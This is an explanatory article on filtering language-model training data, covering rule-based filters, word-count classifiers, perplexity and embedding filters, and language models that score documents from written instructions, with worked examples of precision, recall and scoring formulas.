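# Filtering AI training data with a language model that follows written instructions

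## What is training-data filtering, and what does it try to remove?

Training-data filtering is the removal of unwanted text from a dataset before a developer trains a language model on it. Developers first filtered with fixed rules and small statistical classifiers. Now they often use another language model for part of the work. It takes a written instruction and a piece of text, and outputs whether to keep the text. A language model used this way is an instructed filter.

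Filtering comes before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, gives a range of 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Held's own project, an open effort named Marin, began its latest large run with 18.71 billion documents, averaging about 1,350 tokens each. A document is usually the text of a single web page. No human staff could check a collection of that size, so the sorting has to be automatic.

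### Why developers discard most of the web

Much of this text traces back to Common Crawl, a non-profit that uses a program to collect pages from the open web and publishes them about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all collected within two weeks. Only about a third of the addresses were new to the archive, so successive releases overlap heavily. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), most developers train on a web crawl that shares at least some pages with Common Crawl.

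Very little of the crawl ends up in a finished model's training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a process that started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Simple rules cut that to 38.7 billion; length filters alone removed 40 percent of the starting pool, because many web pages are either extremely long or only a few words long. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number.

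Other open collections are filtered about as heavily. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) estimate that roughly 1 percent of Common Crawl survives in DCLM-Baseline, a widely studied public training set. They also doubt that such heavy filtering will always help. When they trained models on small samples of the crawl, large enough models trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Whether a page counts as junk therefore depends partly on the computing budget, since a model could learn something from a page that isn't worth the computing time today.

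### Low-quality text and harmful text

A developer may remove a document from the training data because the model would learn little from it, or because the model would learn something bad. These two reasons require different judgments, but developers often use the same pipeline for both.

Low-quality text includes spam, navigation menus, shop-page boilerplate such as "items in cart", and pages that a machine translated badly or assembled from fragments. Developers remove it mostly to avoid wasting compute, since training on a token from a cookie notice takes as much compute as training on one from a textbook.

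Harmful text is a broader category. It includes abuse and sexual content, which developers remove mainly to keep a model from producing the same. It also includes hazardous knowledge, such as information that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Unlike an insult, a passage on virus cultivation may be unremarkable in tone and dangerous only if read by the few people who could misuse it. Some developers also count private information as harmful and remove it. The Olmo 3 team, for example, screened its academic PDFs for documents that were never meant to be public, such as bank statements.

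The same raw data can contain both unsafe and low-quality text. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, examined the 300 most frequent web domains in their raw data for each language. They found unsafe sites and low-quality machine translations, and blocked those domains entirely (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

Bad writing and bad content don't necessarily go together, so a filter for one won't reliably catch the other. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) scored documents in two public text collections for quality and toxicity, then trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions. The quality score rewarded resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and books, and the toxicity score came from a classifier for profane, explicit, insulting or threatening text. Documents with high toxicity had higher quality scores than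 documents with low toxicity, partly because books combine well-edited sentences with strong language and erotic scenes.

Removing low-quality text helped the trained models answer most kinds of questions better, but it also made them more likely to generate toxic text. Removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, so the quality score alone does not explain the effect. Removing toxic text made the models' output less toxic but their answers weaker. At the strictest toxicity setting on one of the collections, question-answering performance fell by an average of 2.7 percent, though some of that loss may come from having 39 percent less text to train on.

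The conflict is sharper for hazardous knowledge. A clear and accurate laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus would do well on any sensible measure of writing, so a quality filter that works as intended would keep it, even though its clarity is what makes it a risk. Developers can't just remove everything technical either. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out that general scientific knowledge is dual-use because it helps both legitimate researchers and would-be attackers. They leave open how precisely a filter can target the harmful part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Data Filtering* that hazardous passages also appear inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that must keep or drop a whole document will sometimes have to either keep the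 hazardous passage or lose the harmless text around it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters assign each document a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score that separates the documents kept from those removed. For example, Longpre and colleagues used a toxicity classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. On C4, a public collection that Google researchers built from Common Crawl, a threshold of 0.95 removed 2 percent of the text and a threshold of 0.3 removed 39 percent. A developer can also use scores to decide how often a document appears in training. The Olmo 3 team dropped the lowest-scoring 40 percent of web text within each topic and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times.

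Suppose a collection holds 100 documents, 10 of them harmful, and a filter scores each one for harm. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 12 documents, of which 8 are harmful. The 4 harmless documents it flagged are false positives. The 2 harmful ones it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserved flagging, here 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of deserving documents that the filter flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. F1 combines them into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

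F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.73. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide, because a filter that flagged nothing at all would be right about 90 documents in 100. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Flagged | Truly harmful | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
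| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 0.57 |

The example makes the filter look more precise than it would usually be, because harmful documents are usually much rarer than one in ten. If the same 10 harmful documents were in a pool of 10,000, and the filter's error rates stayed the same as at the 0.5 threshold, it would still catch 8 of them but would also flag about 444 harmless documents. Precision would drop from 67 percent to under 2 percent solely because harmful documents make up a smaller share of the pool.

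A developer's aim determines whether it is worse to miss unwanted documents or to remove harmless ones. A missed spam page wastes a little computing time, but a missed document on weapons may teach the model what the filter was meant to keep out. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering for biological hazards, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed too much in order to miss less. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier from that study reaches 98 percent recall at 44 percent precision, which means that more than half of what it flags is harmless. The topic classifier behind Olmo 3 has 89 percent precision and 58 percent recall on adult content, so it is seldom wrong when it applies the label but misses more than four in ten of the pages that should carry it. The classifiers' F1 scores, about 0.61 and 0.70, don't show this difference in the errors they make.

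All these figures also depend on the test documents being labeled correctly. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they call a document toxic when it triggers the classifier, and that a human reader might disagree.

### Testing the model that results

Precision and recall measure the filter's performance, so researchers have to test the model to find out how filtering affected it. The same few measures appear throughout the literature.

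MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. WMDP is a four-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from trained models, reports that WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts a held-out text. It is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, divided by the text's length in bytes, and lower is better.

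*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so the benchmark tests knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or lies close to it. A low score is therefore indirect evidence of safety. Random guessing gives a score of about 25 percent, and small models often score only slightly higher, which leaves little room to see an effect. Chen and colleagues paired WMDP with the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, reasoning that a well-aimed filter should lower the WMDP score without changing the MMLU score. Bits per byte helps where multiple-choice scores are too coarse, and the Olmo 3 team used it to compare data choices on small models.

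### Why filter before training

Developers remove low-quality text before training because no later step can recover the computing time used to train on it. The case for removing harmful text this early is less obvious, because developers have other tools. They can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program that blocks dangerous answers, or attempt unlearning, which is further training or editing meant to erase particular knowledge.

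Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would work, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as computationally infeasible in most cases. Unlearning takes less compute, but its effects tend not to last. Shilov and colleagues used a standard unlearning method to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Further training on 13 million tokens of biology text restored the model's original performance on the subject. Models that had never seen the filtered articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach that level. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over corrections applied after training in much larger models.

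Filtering only increases the amount of training a model needs to learn the removed material, and sometimes not by much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) agree that filtering outlasts unlearning, but their filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones on medical text after training on only about 100,000 tokens of it. Resistance to relearning matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can download one and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

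Because filtering happens before training, a developer who sets the filter's threshold badly finds out only after training a model, and has to train another to correct the mistake.

### From rules to written instructions

Most of the earlier dates come from Longpre and colleagues' catalogue of early models and from the history in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a paper on German training data.

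- 2019: fixed rules, for the C4 collection and Google's T5 model.
- 2020: a trained quality classifier, for OpenAI's GPT-3; in the same year, scoring by small language models, for the CCNet collection.
- 2023: selection for "textbook-quality" text, for Microsoft's Phi models.
- 2024: a fast linear classifier, for DCLM-Baseline; in the same year, a language model as grader, in work by Wettig and colleagues.
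- August 2025: a language model with a written set of rules on CBRN content, in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.
- December 2025: language-model scoring of web pages, for the open model in *K2-V2* (2025), with about 22 percent of documents kept.

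## How do rules, simple classifiers and language models judge a document differently?

"Vaccines are safe, not dangerous" and "Vaccines are dangerous, not safe" contain the same five words but make opposite claims. Many training-data filters cannot tell these sentences apart because they measure only a document's vocabulary or layout. Filters that can tell them apart take more computing time, and their decisions are harder to trace.

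### Rules

A rule is a test that a programmer writes by hand, such as a minimum length. Google researchers used one of the best-known early sets of rules to build the C4 collection, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept only lines that ended in a period, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. They dropped every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose. They also dropped every page that contained any word from a public blocklist of obscene terms, whatever the rest of the page was about.

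DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, set out in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), depended more on the form of a text. A document had to have between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters. It also had to contain at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with", which a list of search keywords seldom does. A document failed for repetition if more than 30 percent of its lines were duplicates, or if its most frequent two-word phrase made up more than 20 percent of its characters.

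The Gopher team chose rules because it worried that a classifier trained to prefer text like Wikipedia would erase some dialects. It also avoided word blocklists because they remove too much harmless text associated with minority groups. But its rules don't measure meaning. Swapping one vaccine sentence for the other in a long article would not change the word count, the mean word length or the result of the common-word test.

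Both sets are obsolete as complete filters, but parts of them are still used. Mohri and colleagues list Gopher's repetition and common-word tests among the early cleaning steps of DCLM-Baseline. In their survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Hao and colleagues describe such rules as transparent and needing little compute, but limited to surface properties and in need of new thresholds for each collection or language. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai training corpus, needed individual adjustments to Gopher's thresholds.

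Even when a rule is easy to understand, it is hard to predict whether it will help. C4's end-punctuation rule removes about 30 percent of tokens, according to Xu and colleagues, and the FineWeb collection replaced it with milder tests. *Dolma* (2024), another open collection, kept that rule and discarded most of C4's others. In Dolma's trials with 1.2-billion-parameter models, the punctuation rule alone did better than either the full C4 set or the full Gopher set, and adding it to Gopher's rules did best.

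### Classifiers that count words

A statistical classifier learns its standard from examples. One of the simplest kinds is logistic regression, which computes a probability p from the words in a document:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. Words with positive weights push p towards 1, and those with negative weights push it towards 0. The developer supplies a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples, and a training program adjusts the weights until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. Nobody has to write down what makes a document good, because the classifier uses whatever difference in vocabulary best separates the two sets.

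OpenAI used this method for GPT-3, as Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The features were word counts. A hash function assigned each word to one of a fixed number of slots, which kept the table of weights to a manageable size.

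OpenAI did not release the filter, as *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) points out, so outside researchers had to build their own versions. The version in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reached an F1 score of 90.4 percent. That score measures how well the classifier separates curated sources from random web pages, not good pages from bad ones.

GPT-3's filter kept documents at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of using a fixed threshold. For each document with score s, the program drew a random number, usually close to zero, and kept the document if the number was larger than 1 − s. With OpenAI's setting, α = 9, the chance that a draw exceeds t is (1 + t)⁻⁹, so the chance of keeping a document is (2 − s)⁻⁹. That chance was 1 in 512 for a score of 0, 2.6 percent for 0.5 and 42 percent for 0.9. The filter always kept documents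 with a score of 1.

Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring text, but also some that did not resemble their positive examples. A fixed threshold would have excluded any such page that scored below it. Lowering α makes the rule keep more text. For *The Pile* (2021), an open collection that copied the method with a different classifier, the developers set α to 3 and kept 24 percent of the web text. At α = 9 they would have kept 6 percent.

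#### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to remove false claims about vaccines and trains a logistic regression in which p is the probability that a text makes such a claim. Take these made-up weights: 0.8 for "vaccines", 0 for "are", −0.9 for "safe", 0.3 for "not" and 1.2 for "dangerous", with b = −1.0. For "Vaccines are safe, not dangerous" the sum is

−1.0 + 0.8 + 0 − 0.9 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 0.4

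and p is 0.60. "Vaccines are dangerous, not safe" has the same terms in a different order, so it also gets 0.60. Better weights would not help, because the order of the terms never affects the sum.

The calculation ignores punctuation, but real filters may not. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* splits text only at spaces, so it treats "safe," with a comma and "safe" without one as different words. The position of the comma alone could therefore give the two sentences different scores.

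A developer can recover some word order by also counting pairs of neighboring words. Let "are safe" have a weight of −1.5, "not dangerous" −1.0, "are dangerous" 1.5 and "not safe" 1.0, with 0 for all other pairs. The two sentences now score very differently:

| Text | Sum, single words | p | Sum, with pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe, not dangerous | 0.4 | 0.60 | −2.1 | 0.11 |
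| Vaccines are dangerous, not safe | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 0.95 |

Pairs solve this example but fail on a slightly longer one. With the same weights, "Vaccines are dangerous" has a sum of 2.5 (p = 0.92) and "Vaccines are safe" has a sum of −2.6 (p = 0.07). Putting "It is a myth that" in front of each sentence reverses its meaning, so both verdicts should flip. But the new words and pairs are the same in both sentences, so they add the same amount to both sums. That amount would have to be below −2.5 to flip the first verdict and above 2.6 to flip the second, which is impossible. A feature for the whole phrase "myth that vaccines are dangerous" would solve this, but most five-word phrases are too rare for a classifier to learn reliable weights for them.

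#### fastText

Many developers today use fastText, a fast linear classifier that Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. It looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each word, averages the vectors over the document, and feeds the average to a linear classifier. In symbols, it computes f(BAx), where x holds the word frequencies, A holds the word vectors, B holds the classifier's weights, and f turns the result into probabilities.

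Although fastText uses vectors, each word still has one net weight per category, as in logistic regression, because multiplying by A and then by B is the same as multiplying once by their product. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) also finds that the intermediate layer is not needed for accuracy. So fastText, like logistic regression, has trouble with the vaccine sentences unless the developer adds word pairs, and it has trouble with "myth" even with those pairs.

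It is very fast, though. Joulin and colleagues trained it on an ordinary multicore processor with more than a billion words in under ten minutes, then classified half a million sentences in less than a minute. Adding word pairs improved its accuracy on their sentiment tests by 1 to 4 percent.

The best-known fastText quality filter produced DCLM-Baseline. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained it on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples and kept the top-scoring 10 percent of documents. The negatives were random web pages that had already passed a set of rules. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-written set of instructions and responses. The other half were questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-scoring answer. A high score therefore means roughly that a page resembles a well-answered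 question. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) contrasts this with the encyclopedic or book-like prose that earlier filters favored.

The choice of training examples affected the classifier's results more than the choice of features. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the filtered text and averaged their scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding word pairs as features raised the average from 40.0 to 41.0, although a broader average over 53 tasks fell slightly. Replacing the positive examples with Wikipedia articles lowered the 22-task average from 41.0 to 35.7.

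A classifier can also learn things from its examples that nobody intended. At least one of the headings "See Also" and "References" appears in 90 percent of the Wikipedia articles that Li and colleagues used. They deleted both headings before training so the classifier would have to rely on the articles' content.

Linear classifiers are still used to filter documents by topic as well as quality. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes one that removes documents about astronomy, about the programming language Rust, or in Chinese, based on each document's first 512 tokens. By changing only the threshold, the researchers could reduce Chinese text to 1 percent of its original amount and Rust to 3 percent, but astronomy only to 10 percent. Chinese has its own characters and Rust its own syntax, while astronomy shares much of its vocabulary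 with other subjects. The researchers identified the target text by surface features too, such as the density of astronomy terms, so these figures don't show how well the classifier would agree with a careful reader.

### Neural filters without instructions

Some filters use a neural network but give it no written description of what to keep. A perplexity filter is one example. It takes a small language model trained on reference text, such as Wikipedia, and measures how poorly the model predicts each new document:

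perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after processing the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The developer keeps documents with low perplexity, on the theory that they resemble the reference text.

Word order affects perplexity because the model predicts each word from the words before it. But predictability is a poor guide to truth or usefulness. Both vaccine sentences are short and grammatical, so their scores would probably be close. The Gopher team rejected this approach partly because repetitive text is easy to predict and can score well even when the reference text is good. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, write that perplexity filters are also slow and become unreliable on noisy text, which is what a filter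 most needs to handle. Their alternative uses only how common each token is in the collection, and Xu and colleagues say it cuts the time required more than a thousandfold.

An embedding classifier first uses a neural network to convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole passage. A small classifier then scores that list. Most of these networks are transformers, the same type of network as current language models. A transformer repeatedly updates the numbers for each word using the words around it and each word's position. "Myth" can therefore change what "dangerous" contributes to the embedding, which is impossible in a weighted sum of separate words. Whether the classifier uses this context well still depends on its training examples.

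The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages from 2024, is of this kind. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) that it has 110 million parameters and can read up to 512 tokens. An average document in Held's collection is well over twice that long, so the score often depends on only part of the page. To train the classifier, the developers first had a large language model grade sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, following written criteria. They then trained the small classifier to reproduce those grades. A small model trained this way is called a distilled classifier, and it never receives the criteria themselves. Newer versions, such as those in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), use networks that handle many languages,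 and they keep the top 10 percent of documents.

Even a network that takes context into account may learn to give higher scores for style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. The average score rose with all three classifiers they used, including FineWeb-Edu's. Between 5 and just over 7 percent of the pages scored 2 or lower in their original form but passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting. These figures are approximate because some rewrites may have changed more than the presentation.

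Part of the problem came from the language model that supplied the grades. The researchers asked students to apply the same written criteria to 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's.

Developers can also retrain, or fine-tune, an entire language model as a classifier. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on several hundred thousand documents that a larger model had labeled. The smaller classifier rejected useful text, and restoring that text produced the most consistent gains on benchmarks. Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 graphics-processor hours.

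### Filters that follow written instructions

An instructed filter is also a transformer, but it receives the standard as text along with the document. Li and colleagues tested one by asking a 7-billion-parameter model whether a passage was well structured, offered useful facts, taught how to carry out open-ended tasks such as writing letters, and was free from harmful content. They instructed the model to answer yes if the passage met most of these criteria. A fastText classifier did better in their comparison of quality filters, so the ability to follow instructions does not by itself make a filter better.

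A reader can find faults in a written standard before anyone runs the filter. The instruction above requires a text to meet only most of the criteria, so a clear and informative text that is also harmful could pass. A developer could fix this by editing one sentence, whereas making the same change to a trained classifier would require collecting new examples and retraining it.

Written instructions can also express distinctions that are hard to convey with examples. A developer could ask the model to remove texts that claim vaccines are dangerous but keep those that report the claim in order to rebut it. The model has learned from its own training what a rebuttal usually looks like, so the developer does not have to supply thousands of samples. But that training also affects how the model interprets the instruction, so two models may apply the same wording differently.

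### How the methods compare

| Filter | What it uses | Source of the standard | How to change the standard | Explanation of a decision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Length, symbols, listed words, repetition | A programmer's definition | Edit the rule | The exact test that failed | Usually fastest |
| Linear classifier | Counts of words and short phrases | Example documents | Change the examples and retrain | The exact weights that made up the score | Very fast |
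| Perplexity filter | How predictable each token is | Reference text | Retrain on other text | Which passages were hard to predict | Often slow |
| Embedding or fine-tuned classifier | Words in context, sometimes only part of the page | Examples, often labeled by a language model | Relabel and retrain | Little beyond the score | Slower than linear |
| Instructed filter | Words in context, plus the instruction | A written definition, as the model interprets it | Edit the instruction | A written reason, if requested | Usually slowest |

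The simple methods are strongest where a developer needs to know why a document passed. *MarineSparkLM-4B* (2026), which describes a model for marine engineering, first kept any document that contained a keyword from a list. It traced each off-topic document to the keyword that had let it in, and found that these were ordinary words such as "control" and "riser". It then required several matches for such words, but a single specialist term was still enough. One fitness article still passed because it contained "thruster", which is also the name of an exercise. The rule can't distinguish the two meanings, but the cause of the error is easy to see.

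A linear classifier is nearly as easy to inspect. In the vaccine example, "dangerous" contributes exactly 1.2 to the sum, and anyone can recompute the result. Hashing makes this harder when several words share a slot. An instructed filter can give its reasons in plain language, which is more convenient, but the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

Rules and linear classifiers also always give the same text the same score, so a developer can rerun them and check that a change had only the intended effect. An instructed filter's answer can vary between runs if the developer samples the model's words at random, and it can change when the model is updated.

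Developers often combine methods. DCLM-Baseline's developers applied rules and removed duplicates, then used a fastText classifier to score the remaining documents. *Dolma* reports some evidence that rules and model-based filters select for different things, because applying its rules did not change the share of documents that a model-based filter rated as high quality.

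## How does a language model's reading become a score?

A threshold needs a number for every document, but a language model produces text. The model does compute numbers on the way to that text, however. At each step it calculates a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

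where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Some filters use these probabilities directly. Others use a grade that the model writes out, or its choice between two documents.

Many of the resulting scores lie between 0 and 1. They can be read as the probability that a document is good or harmful only if they are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80 percent of the documents with a harm score of 0.8 are harmful. An uncalibrated filter can still work if it ranks documents in roughly the right order, but the developer then has to find the threshold by trial and error.

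### The likelihood of a set phrase

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, gave their model no instruction. They measured how likely an inflammatory sentence would be to follow each document. They wrote four such sentences, or trigger phrases, including "Antifa is anti-American". They then took an excerpt from the beginning of each document, added a phrase to the end, and used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to compute the log-likelihood of the phrase t after the excerpt d:

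log p(t | d) = Σₖ log p(tₖ | d, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

A racist sentence should be less surprising after a racist page than after a recipe, so the model was used to rate how naturally each of four phrases would follow a document. The ratings are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more natural continuation. Each document's score was its highest rating for any of the four phrases. After applying a word blocklist to 366 gigabytes of web text, the researchers removed every document that scored above −4.0, which made the collection 3.7 percent smaller.

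Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labeled a sample by hand. Of the documents that the filter had marked for removal, 9.4 percent were harmful, compared with 0.7 percent of the others. The score was therefore related to harm, but its precision was very low. About 83 percent of the marked documents were harmless, and another 6 percent described hateful views in order to explain or oppose them. If the same shares hold at the final threshold, the filter caught only about a third of the harmful documents, because far more documents were unmarked than marked. One page that it removed contained a website's rules for reader comments and scored −3.99.

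Even this imprecise filter reduced the toxicity of what the trained models wrote. Ngo and colleagues trained models of 355 million parameters and used an automatic classifier to score the most toxic text each model generated. Maximum toxicity was 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with the blocklist alone and 0.78 with the blocklist and all four phrases. One of the phrases alone lowered it to 0.75, so adding phrases did not always help.

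The score is not calibrated. It depends on the wording of the phrase and on what the model has learned, so a score of −4.0 does not mean the same thing with a different phrase or model. Ngo and colleagues found that phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia for finding harmful text, perhaps because their data contained so much news. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text that was even related to the phrases.

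### The probability of "yes"

A developer can also ask the model a yes-or-no question about a passage and score the passage by the probability that the next token is "yes". The model doesn't have to write an answer. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) named this method Ask-LLM in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*. They gave the model a passage and asked whether it would be informative for training a language model. In the prompt, they defined an informative passage as one that is well formatted, contains some usable knowledge of the world, and has no harmful content.

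Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Data Selection with Language Models for Mathematical Texts*, used a similar score to build AutoMathText, a collection of mathematical documents. Their version ignores every token except the two permitted answers:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Ask-LLM's score instead divides by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary, according to *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024), which adapts the method. If the exponentials of all the other tokens added up to 3.0, the same logits would give 7.39 / 12.04, or 0.61. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the document under the first formula and reject it under the second. The model may also split its "yes"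 among several tokens, such as "yes" and "Yes", so a developer has to decide which ones to count.

Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether each text showed mathematical intelligence and whether it was suitable for learning mathematics, then multiplied the two scores. A page on matrix addition scored 0.991 and 0.954, for a product of about 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent, which is unlikely for such similar questions, and the researchers call the result only a pseudo-probability. The product still separated some texts that an older classifier had confused. A short complaint about a comment on a mathematics forum scored 0.00001, while the older classifier, which seemed to respond mainly to digits and mathematical symbols, gave it 0.83.

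The main evidence for Ask-LLM comes from training models on C4. Sachdeva and colleagues compared 19 ways of selecting 10 to 80 percent of the collection. They trained every model on 524 billion tokens, so models with smaller selections repeated them more times. Models trained on Ask-LLM's selections did better than models trained on all of C4, even when the filter had rejected 90 percent of it, and they learned up to 70 percent faster. For a model of 800 million parameters, the best selections closed about a third of the performance gap to the next larger model. The same model did clearly worse when trained on the 20 percent of text with the lowest perplexity than when trained on all of C4. Ask-LLM scores and perplexity scores showed no correlation, which suggests that Ask-LLM's question measures something other than how predictable the text is.

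Zhang and colleagues tested their score by training existing models further on about 2.5 billion tokens of mathematical web text selected using the score. This raised Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 12.9 to 16.1 percent on a test of competition mathematics. Training on an equal amount of randomly chosen text from the same collection raised it to 14.3 percent.

Neither study shows that the scores are calibrated, and in practice they can cluster near the top of the range. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used the probability of "yes" to screen the openings of short sentences for plausibility. Most scores were close to 1, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.90. A threshold of 0.5, the natural choice for a calibrated probability, would have removed very few openings.

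### A written grade

Many filters have the model give a grade instead, such as FineWeb-Edu's score from 0 to 5. A grade is easy to read and allows for degrees of quality, but models tend to use only a few of the available values. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models grade political texts from 1 to 9. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. With grades like these, raising a filter's threshold from 3 to 7 would change almost nothing, but raising it from 8 to 9 would affect a large share of the collection.

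Licht and colleagues attribute this bunching to training, because some numbers are much more common than others in the training text. The phrase "25 percent" occurs about 5 million times in the Dolma collection, against about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". A finer scale doesn't prevent bunching, since scores from 0 to 100 are often multiples of 5 or 10. Different models' scores also bunch at different values, so a 6 from one model may not mean the same as a 6 from another.

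Part of the problem is that a written grade discards information. The model assigns a probability to every possible grade, but its answer contains only one of them. A developer can use the rest by taking a weighted average:

score = Σₖ k · p(k) / Σₖ p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of grade k. Suppose a model gives two documents these probabilities:

| | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Most likely grade | Weighted average |
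|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Document B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.7 |

The written grades are identical, but the averages put document A ahead.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the average on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen the better one. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average agreed with people more often than the most likely judgment did. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. On one test, a small Llama model gave the same most likely grade to both answers in 35 percent of the pairs, and in those pairs the average identified the better answer 69 percent of the time. The average also had a lower squared error, which indicates better calibration.

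Asking the model to explain its reasoning before grading often made the scores worse. After writing out its reasons, the small Llama model put nearly all the probability on one grade, so averaging across the grades added little information. Its accuracy with averaged grades fell from 79.3 percent without an explanation to 72.7 percent with one.

The same difficulty arises when a model gives almost all the probability to one grade. Licht and colleagues found that averaging barely changed the grades from Llama-3.3-70B for this reason. Its scores ranked the advertisements well but did not accurately reflect the distances between them. Commercial services also may not supply all the probabilities needed for averaging. For more than 90 percent of the texts that the researchers sent to GPT-4o, the 20 most likely tokens that the service returned did not include every possible grade.

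*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also reports that scores based on the full set of probabilities usually beat the written grade. The scale range that worked best changed with the model and the dataset. None of these three studies used web documents, so they support the averaging method but don't show how much it would improve a training-data filter.

### A choice between two documents

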